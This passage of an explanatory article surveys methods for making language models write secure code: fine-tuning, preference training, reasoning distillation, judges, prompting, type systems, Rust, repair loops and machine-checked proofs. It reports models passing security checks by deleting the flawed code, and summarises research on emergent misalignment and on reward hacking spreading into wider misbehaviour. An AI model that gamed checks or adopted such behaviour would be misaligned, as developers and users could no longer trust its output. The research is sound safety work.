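If the model gives an insecure token a probability of 90%, the penalty for that token is −log(0.1), or about 2.3. At 10%, the penalty is about 0.1. The model can therefore reduce its total loss by making the insecure tokens unlikely. The label only determines which formula applies, and the word "insecure" is never part of the model's input.

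SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs from roughly 60–70% to about 90% across six models and 60 test scenarios. HumanEval scores fell by one to three percentage points.

### Secure examples alone, or both?

The team also trained two models without the penalty, so the models learned only from the secure versions. This experiment comes closest to comparing the two approaches directly. The table shows the ablation results from *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* as the percentage of programs that were secure.

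| Training | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 62.9 | 69.9 |
| With secure versions | 87.0 | 79.0 |
| With secure versions and the penalty on insecure ones | 92.1 | about 90 |
| The same, without masks | 79.9 | 80.3 |

The penalty added about 5 points for StarCoder-1B and nearly 11 for Phi-2. Secure examples alone provided more than four-fifths of the total gain for StarCoder-1B, but less than half for Phi-2. Removing the penalty hardly affected HumanEval scores.

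Training on secure versions alone still depended on insecure code, however, because it kept the masks, which a developer can only make by comparing the secure version with the insecure one. Removing the masks reduced the security of StarCoder-1B's code more than removing the penalty did, and for Phi-2 the reduction was almost as large as from removing the penalty. Insecure examples may therefore help partly by showing which few tokens of the secure version matter.

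A later result seems to show that insecure examples don't help in every method. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) compares two versions of a method that generates its own training examples. Across four models, the version named "secure" consistently did better than the one named "vul. secure". This conclusion assumes that the second version also used vulnerable code, as its name suggests.

CodeQL also both selected SafeCoder's new training pairs and judged the finished models. The Semgrep filtering experiment had the same problem.

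### Secure programs that no longer work

A program can also pass a security check because it doesn't do its task. The original tests of SVEN and SafeCoder couldn't detect this, because they measured security on one set of tasks and correctness on another. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) ran both kinds of check on the same programs in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, later retitled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*. They used more than 2,300 Python tasks to test SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that don't retrain the model.

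On BigCodeBench, the easier of the two sets of tasks, SVEN and SafeCoder both lowered the share of programs that worked and had no detected flaw. The results for DeepSeek-Coder show why. The original model wrote 146 programs that worked but had a detected flaw. With SVEN, 69 of the 146 no longer had a detected flaw but stopped working, and with SafeCoder, 20 did.

Dai and colleagues read these programs. In 75% of the SVEN cases and 60% of the SafeCoder cases, the model had left out the code that contained the flaw. In one case from another method, only the imports and the first line of the function remained. About 9% of the SVEN cases were junk, such as the word "task" repeated. In a quarter of the SafeCoder cases, the flaw was still there and the analysers had missed it.

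SVEN also broke 59% of the DeepSeek-Coder programs that were already working and secure, and SafeCoder broke 28%.

The study's other criticism concerns CodeQL, which rated nearly 100% of the programs secure, even those by the original models. In a small sample checked by hand, 21 programs were vulnerable and CodeQL found two. Some of the manual judgements are debatable. One program that the paper counts as vulnerable runs a user-supplied script without checking it for malicious commands, but the task was to run the script. Still, the other analysers also flagged far more programs than CodeQL did.

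The results may understate how well SVEN and SafeCoder work in general, since the models were small and the tasks differed from those the methods were designed for. But three of SafeCoder's developers seem to have accepted the main criticism. They co-wrote *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges that the SVEN and SafeCoder papers did not test whether the programs written for the security tasks worked. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, the preference-training experiment described earlier, did not test this either.

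### Preference training

Preference training is a more recent way to use pairs. SafeCoder scores the two versions separately, while preference training scores the gap between them. In a common form, direct preference optimisation, the loss is

loss = − log σ( β [ log (P(a) / P₀(a)) − log (P(b) / P₀(b)) ] )

Here *a* is the secure answer, *b* is the insecure one and P₀ is the model before this training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds to the gap. The loss falls when *a* becomes more likely relative to *b*.

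The loss can therefore fall even if the secure answer becomes less likely, as long as the insecure answer's probability drops faster. This is a risk when the two answers share most of their tokens. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* addressed this by focusing the comparison on the tokens that matter for security, much as SVEN's mask does.

### Teaching a model to think about security

SecPI uses no examples labelled as insecure. It is for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When one such model, QwQ 32B, was asked for a function that puts a username into a welcome message on a web page, its reasoning didn't cover cross-site scripting. Its code removed spaces from the name when the prompt told it to write secure code, but that doesn't prevent cross-site scripting.

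Wang and colleagues had a language model pick out 1,327 programming tasks in which a vulnerability was possible. A stronger model, DeepSeek R1, then solved each task using a detailed prompt that told it to list the types of weakness that might apply, draft the code, and revise it to avoid them. The team fine-tuned other models on DeepSeek R1's reasoning and code but left out the prompt, so that the models learned to reason this way without being asked. Training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100.

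They used two benchmarks that run each program to test both function and security: BaxBench and CWEval, a set of about 120 smaller tasks. These are the percentages for QwQ 32B:

| Version | CWEval, works and is secure | CWEval, secure among those that work | BaxBench, works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2 | 57.5 | 18.4 |
| General security reminder | 54.1 | 66.1 | 18.1 |
| Detailed prompt | 60.7 | 77.6 | 18.4 |
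| After SecPI training | 62.2 | 87.5 | 22.0 |

SecPI passes the joint test that SVEN and SafeCoder failed. All three other models that Wang and colleagues trained also improved on both benchmarks. But on CWEval, the detailed prompt alone gave QwQ most of the gain in working, secure programs, so the training mainly made the prompt unnecessary. On BaxBench, the training helped even though the prompt didn't.

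SecPI also reduced the share of CWEval programs that work, which is the first column divided by the second. It fell from about 84% to 71%, and also fell for the other three models. On programming problems unrelated to security, QwQ's score fell from 59% to 53%, while two of the others improved slightly.

In the most informative experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the prompt and the number of examples the same but changed the training tasks to ones with no apparent security content.

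- Ordinary programming tasks from the same collection raised the secure share of working programs by 26 points, compared with 30 for security-relevant tasks. They raised the share of all programs that worked and were secure by 8 points, compared with 14.
- Puzzles from programming competitions raised the secure share of working programs by only 7.5 points and slightly lowered the share that worked and were secure. Wang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek R1 often invented security concerns where none existed.

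So a model can learn to write more secure code from tasks that have little to do with security, as long as the examples show it how to look for problems. This fits the earlier finding that models often leave out the right defence even when they are able to write it. The benefit also carried over to other flaws. After training only on injection tasks, QwQ wrote working, secure code about 9 points more often on memory-safety tasks.

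Telling DeepSeek R1 which weaknesses to avoid made its examples less useful for training. The original QwQ did best when a prompt named the weakness, but training on reasoning produced with such prompts worked much less well than the general method. The reasoning started from the named weaknesses, so the model didn't learn to find them itself.

SecPI isn't safe-only training either, because nobody checked that DeepSeek R1's programs were secure. Wang and colleagues suggest filtering them in future.

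The paper also compares SecPI with PurpCode, a model trained by reinforcement learning on 78,000 examples. On CWEval, 31% of PurpCode's programs worked and were secure, compared with 54% for the closest SecPI model. The two started from different versions of the Qwen model, so the gap doesn't reflect only the difference in training methods.

### A score for each step

Labelled insecure code can also be used to train a separate model that judges programs. In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to score code while another model is still writing it. They split each function into steps, mostly at blank lines. They labelled a step vulnerable if it came from the vulnerable version and contained code that the fix changed. They labelled all other steps secure, including every step of the fixed version.

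The reward for a step is the probability that it is secure minus the probability that it is vulnerable:

rₜ = P(secure) − P(vulnerable)

If the judge is 90% sure that a step is secure, the reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it is 80% sure that the step is vulnerable, the reward is −0.6. The program's score is an average of these rewards, weighted in proportion to exp(−rₜ/τ) so that dangerous steps count for more. With τ set to 1, two steps at 0.8 and one at −0.6 give a score of about −0.14. A plain average would give 0.33, making the bad step easy to overlook.

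Yu and colleagues had two Qwen models write 20 candidate programs for each CWEval task and used three methods to choose the best one. The table gives the percentage of chosen programs that worked, followed by the percentage that worked and were secure.

| How the program was chosen | 7-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 56.8 / 32.7 | 67.1 / 41.6 |
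| A general-purpose judge | 57.1 / 38.7 | 73.1 / 47.9 |
| SecCodePRM | 59.7 / 42.9 | 78.2 / 54.6 |

SecCodePRM improved security and correctness together. It doesn't change the model that writes the code, so that model can't lose programming ability. The general-purpose judge, which had no security training, produced about half of the gain in working, secure programs. The drawback is that the model has to write 20 programs for each one kept.

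SecCodePRM's results as a detector varied widely between datasets. On PrimeVul, it judged both the vulnerable and the fixed function correctly in 94% of pairs, far more than any other detector described so far. On SVEN's smaller, hand-checked dataset, its accuracy was 72%. The PrimeVul score may therefore be partly due to patterns in that dataset.

### Insecure examples in the prompt

A developer can also show a model insecure code in the request, without any training. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (May 2026) compared this with other methods. In one strategy, the request included the model's own earlier code, with a warning that it was insecure and an instruction not to write code like it. The researchers added up the severity scores of all the weaknesses that CodeQL found, then measured how far each strategy lowered the total. The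 ranges cover the averages for different models.

| Strategy | Reduction in total severity |
|---|---|
| Insecure example in the request | 9–34% |
| List of secure practices | 40–50% |
| Security instructions written by the model itself | 53–69% |
| Fine-tuning on secure examples | 76–83% |

Insecure examples in the request helped least. In JavaScript, they increased the number of programs with a weakness by about 6% on average. The researchers suggest the examples may have reinforced the pattern they were meant to prevent. The request also didn't explain what was wrong with the code, so a model could easily avoid a part that wasn't the problem.

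Fine-tuning on secure code had a large lead, but the training examples were secure solutions to the ten test tasks. The fine-tuned model may have mainly learned the answers, so the result is weak evidence that safe-only training helps on new tasks. The study also didn't include fine-tuning on labelled pairs.

The researchers later used tests written by GPT-6 Sol to check whether the programs still worked. Many strategies had little effect on the pass rate, but some lowered it. GPT-5's pass rate in JavaScript fell from 97% to 77% when the request included insecure examples.

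### Insecure code without a label

Training a model to write insecure code without saying so can also change how it behaves outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and receives a program with a vulnerability that nobody mentions. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were of this kind, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

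Two control experiments help explain the result. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't change in this way, so fine-tuning on code in general was not the cause. In the other control, the answers were still insecure, but the user said the code was for a computer security class, which largely prevented the effect. The model apparently learned something different from an insecure answer when the user had a good reason to ask for one.

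Later work found that stating the purpose can help more generally. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added a short instruction to the training examples asking for the unwanted behaviour. When they removed the instruction after training, the model showed much less of that behaviour than one trained without it. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result: telling models during training that cheating on programming tasks was acceptable stopped the cheating from spreading into wider misbehaviour, though the models still learned to cheat.

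SafeCoder's penalty trains the model away from insecure answers, so these experiments don't suggest that it is dangerous. The experiments also used fine-tuning sets that were almost entirely insecure code, whereas Semgrep found security issues in only about 1% of the ordinary functions in the filtering experiment. The results don't show that such a small share would have a similar effect, but they do give developers a reason beyond code security to remove or label insecure answers in fine-tuning data.

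## Which safeguards still hold when code is recombined?

Filtering the training data doesn't control how a model later combines the pieces of code it has learned. Developers therefore need safeguards that still hold after the pieces are combined, or checks on the finished program. Type safety still holds, because if every part of a program passes the type checker, so does the whole. Secrecy can fail when two systems are connected, even if neither leaks anything alone.

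### Type safety

A type describes what kind of value something is, such as a whole number or a piece of text. A function's interface gives the types it takes and returns. Programmers write f : A → B to mean that *f* takes a value of type A and returns one of type B. The basic rule for joining functions is

if f : A → B and g : B → C, then g(f(x)) has type C for every x of type A

The checker compares each function's body with its interface once, and after that uses only the interfaces. If a function calls another from an unrelated program and their interfaces don't fit together, the checker rejects the call.

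For type checking to matter when a program runs, the language's designers have to prove that a well-typed program that hasn't finished can always take another step, and that it will still be well typed after that step. Together, these properties mean that the program never reaches an operation its types don't allow, such as treating a number as a memory address. The computer scientist Robin Milner wrote in 1978 that "well-typed programs cannot go wrong", but "wrong" covers only errors that the types describe.

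Types can describe some preconditions. TensorFlow's `slice_size` was dangerous because nothing in its interface ruled out zero parts. In the programming language Rust, a programmer could write the division like this:

```rust
fn slice_size(input_size: u32, num_splits: NonZeroU32) -> u32 {
    input_size / num_splits.get()
}
```

`u32` is an ordinary whole number, and `NonZeroU32` is one that can't be zero. A program that reads the number of parts from a file gets a `u32`, so the compiler won't let it pass that number to a function that takes a `NonZeroU32` until the programmer converts it and decides what to do if it is zero. The compiler makes the same check in any new program that uses the function.

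Separate types for lengths in bytes and lengths in characters would catch that mix-up too. Most programs use plain integers for both, so the type checker accepts the mistake. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, writes that programmers usually record such assumptions in a comment at best, then the team grows and loses track of them, and the components no longer quite fit together.

### Memory safety in Rust

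Rust applies the same method to memory. Every value has one owner. Other code can borrow it, but at any moment either several parts of the program can read it or one part can change it. A function's interface specifies how long borrowed data must remain available. The compiler can therefore check each function using only the interfaces of the functions it calls. Array positions often depend on the input, so the program checks them at run time.

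These rules stop several of the composition flaws described earlier from corrupting memory. If a Rust program tries to copy a 30-byte Japanese username into a 10-byte buffer, it stops with an error instead of overwriting the memory after the buffer. A multiplication can still produce a size that is too small, but the program can't then write past the end of the space it reserved. An attacker may still be able to shut down a service by triggering the error.

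The guarantee applies only to "safe" Rust. Programmers can mark a block of code `unsafe`, which lets them use memory addresses that the compiler doesn't check. A mistake there can corrupt memory that safe code uses. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) proved that a core version of Rust stays memory-safe if each library containing unsafe code meets a certain condition. Experts can prove that condition one library at a time, so the libraries remain safe when combined, but the compiler alone can no longer guarantee this.

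The guarantee doesn't cover logic errors. A Rust version of `read_message` that doesn't check the recipient would compile and let any user read everyone's messages.

### Secrets that leak when systems are connected

By one common definition, a system keeps its private inputs secret if everything the public sees could have occurred whatever those inputs were. In *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (1988), Daryl McCullough described two systems that each meet this definition but leak when connected.

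In a simplified version, machines A and B both receive private messages and send some at random. At a stop signal, each machine publicly displays whether the total number of messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Neither display alone reveals anything about the incoming messages, because the machine's random messages could have made the total either odd or even.

The machines can be connected so that each sends all its private messages to the other, while A also receives some from outside. If they exchange 7 messages and A receives 3 more from outside, A has handled 10 and displays "even", while B has handled 7 and displays "odd". Anyone who sees both displays can tell that A received an odd number of messages from outside.

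John McLean developed a general theory of such cases in 1994. A single run of a program can break memory safety, and an observer can point to the moment it happens, whereas secrecy depends on which other runs were possible. Connecting two systems rules out some runs, because one system's output now fixes the other's input. Ruling out runs can't harm a property that every run has, such as memory safety, but it can break secrecy by removing the alternative runs that kept the public from working out the secret.

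McCullough also defined a stricter property, restrictiveness, that still holds when systems that have it are connected. As with the encryption schemes and MACs discussed earlier, the parts have to meet a definition designed for combination, and ordinary code is rarely written to meet one.

### Repair with an analyser's help

Developers can also check the program after the model has written it. A tool can then examine each function's callers in that program, which do not exist yet when training data is filtered.

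In a repair loop, a static analyser scans the program and the model revises it in response to the alerts. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with CodeQL on three benchmarks. Every model wrote fewer programs with the targeted flaw after feedback. GPT-4o improved the most, with reductions of 7.3%, 15.7% and 8.7%.

They also had GPT-4o turn CodeQL's alerts into explanations of what was wrong and how to fix it. The explanations helped further on two of the benchmarks, especially for models that follow instructions well. On the third, whose realistic tasks often had several weaknesses at once, they weren't consistently better than the raw alerts.

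A repair loop can only respond to flaws the analyser finds, and the analysers in earlier tests missed many. The model may also clear an alert by removing the feature that triggered it, as SVEN often did, so the loop needs functional tests too.

### Restricting the next token

Constrained decoding acts while the model is writing. Before each token, a separate program works out which tokens would break a rule, sets their probability to zero and scales up the rest:

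P′(x) = P(x) / (total probability of all allowed tokens)

Suppose a model is choosing a hash function and gives MD5 a probability of 60%, SHA-256 30% and other allowed functions 10%. If the rule forbids MD5, the probability of SHA-256 rises to 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%. The model can't write "MD5" there, however often the name appeared in its training data.

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) used rules that required or forbade certain phrases in the generated code. This improved security more than prefix tuning, the method behind SVEN, and needed no special training data. But people have to know which phrases matter for a given task before the model starts generating.

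The rule can also be a type system. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), Mündler, He and colleagues blocked tokens that could not lead to a well-typed TypeScript program. This cut compilation errors by more than half and made the programs work more often. The model can still recombine code flexibly, and the typing rules still apply to the result. However, those rules don't prevent a missing permission check unless someone has made permission part of a type.

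### Prompts tuned against known failures

A plain reminder to write secure code has had mixed results. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead searched for instructions that prevent the mistakes a particular model makes. They first found that plain requests weren't enough, even when they told the models which weaknesses to avoid. Semgrep flagged 23% of the resulting programs on average, and 12.7% were flagged but passed their functional tests.

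SecureForge has three steps:

1. A language model writes ordinary programming requests based on MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses, with all mention of vulnerabilities taken out. The tool keeps those for which the tested model writes flagged code.
2. It rewrites each request again and again to build a larger and more varied set. If the new version leads to flawed code at least as often as the old one, the search moves on to it. If it does so half as often, the search moves with a probability of 50%. This favours risky requests without getting stuck on a single one. The final set contains about 80,000.
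3. A search program tries different standing instructions for the model. After each trial, GPT-5.4 reads the flagged lines and suggests changes, and the search keeps the instructions that work best.

On new requests, the best instructions cut the rate of flagged code by up to 48%, and the programs passed their functional tests about as often as before. Einstein and colleagues also tried 203 tasks based on real conversations between programmers and coding agents, where the share of programs that passed their tests without an alert rose by up to 13.5%. The search cost about $150 per model and works on models whose parameters the developer can't change.

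As in the data-filtering experiment, Semgrep both guided the search and scored the result, so the 48% may overstate the gain in security. The tests covered only single-file Python programs. Almost every type of weakness became rarer, but code injection and missing authentication did not. Einstein and colleagues suspect that authentication depends on design decisions that a single file can't capture, which is also why missing authentication is hard to filter out.

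The tuned instructions work well with a repair loop. Einstein and colleagues let models retry up to 36 times, as long as Semgrep still raised alerts. A few retries with the tuned instructions could leave fewer flagged programs than 30 retries with the ordinary ones.

### Security tests run by agents

Agents can search a finished program for flaws that no analyser rule describes. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

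Later results suggest that false alarms are manageable. In an update on Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, Anthropic reported on 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source projects that its Mythos Preview model had rated as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, confirmed that 90.6% were real, but rated only 62.4% as high or critical. About half of Semgrep's alerts on GPT-4o's programs were correct. These figures don't measure how many flaws went unnoticed.

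A memory error often crashes the program, which gives the agent evidence of a bug. A flaw like the one in `read_message` just makes the program return the wrong person's message. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such logic bugs as violations of unwritten rules about how software should behave, which rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The paper compares four ways of using language models to look for these bugs, and the simplest worked best.

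### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, not just the ones someone tested. Proof languages such as Rocq and Lean break a proof into steps that a small program, the proof checker, can verify. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing these proofs an ideal job for language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, so nobody has to trust the model.

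Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Langley cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel whose developers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library random input and watch for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these programs exit normally for any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The work took a few weeks.

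*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site OpenNET, gives the total length as about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

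The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and all their libraries built in. They also assume that Linux behaves as the researchers modelled it. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load them alongside a different system library, glibc.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder that setting is. A function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version, but 316 in the glibc version used on the team's x86 processor. The team still proved how a complete x86 program behaves from start to finish, under assumptions that include one specific model of processor.

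There is another limit for recombined code. Each of Claude's 239 proofs is about a library together with one test program. An application that calls the same functions in a different order is a different program, and the proof doesn't cover it. To reuse a proof, developers need one for each function, in the form {P} *f* {Q} introduced earlier. Hoare's rule for joining two steps is

if {P} *f* {Q} and {Q} *g* {R}, then {P} *f*; *g* {R}

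If *f* leaves the program in the state that *g* requires, their two proofs combine into one. This is the typing rule with conditions in place of types. The new program must still establish P before it calls *f*, or the proof of the whole program fails at that call.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the stated property. Developers could prove that `read_message` returns the message with the requested number, and the function could still show that message to the wrong user. To rule this out, they would also have to state that only the recipient may read it. If a model writes both the program and the statement, it may leave this condition out of both. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck is now writing the right statements and assumptions.

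A good test of this used lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. That theorem alone doesn't cover a damaged or malicious file from another program.

The test's author, kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the proofs and had a Claude agent attack the code without knowing that it was verified. In more than 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover:

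- The part that reads ZIP archives trusted the file size stated in the archive, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code beneath every Lean program, could add two numbers, get a result too large for the variable, and reserve far too little memory. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct.

The second bug is a version of the overflow chain in MITRE's catalogue, in a layer that the proofs assumed was correct. SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, had similar gaps. Gunton explains that formal verification had established strong properties for certain parts of the system before reviewers discovered the gaps.

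### What each safeguard can guarantee

These safeguards differ from data filtering mainly in what they establish about a finished program and whether that still holds when someone reuses the code.

| Safeguard | What a pass establishes | After the code moves to a new program |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The filter found no flaw in the code that the model learned from | Nothing established about any program |
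| Analyser on the finished program | No rule matches this program | Needs a new scan |
| Fuzzing or exploit tests | None of the attempts succeeded | Needs new tests |
| Type checking | No operation breaks the stated types | Still holds if the new calls pass the checker |
| Proof about a whole program | The stated property holds for every covered input, under the assumptions | Needs a new proof |
| Proof about one function | The stated result follows whenever the precondition holds | Still holds if the new caller meets the precondition |

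Filtering the training data can still reduce the work left for the other safeguards. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are vulnerable and a check catches half of those, leaving 10%. If filtering lowers the initial rate to 11%, the same check leaves 5.5%, assuming it still catches half. But if developers use Semgrep for both filtering and checking, the filter mostly removes flaws that the check would have caught anyway, so the gain would be smaller.

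### The cost of checking

Developers filter training data once per model, but they have to check finished code for every program and often after every change. Computation is the smaller part of the burden. In Kabanov's tests, a separate security review took four to five times as much computation as writing the code alone. That may be acceptable for a login page but wasteful for a throwaway script. Type checking takes seconds, but the programmer has to work in a suitable language and put the important conditions into the types.

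Confirming, sorting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them, according to Anthropic's guide to securing source code. By late May, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source software, and knew of only 97 that had been patched. This software had already been released, so its maintainers have to take the time to assess each report and avoid breaking other people's programs. If code is checked before release, the model that wrote it can usually fix a flaw before anyone depends on the code.
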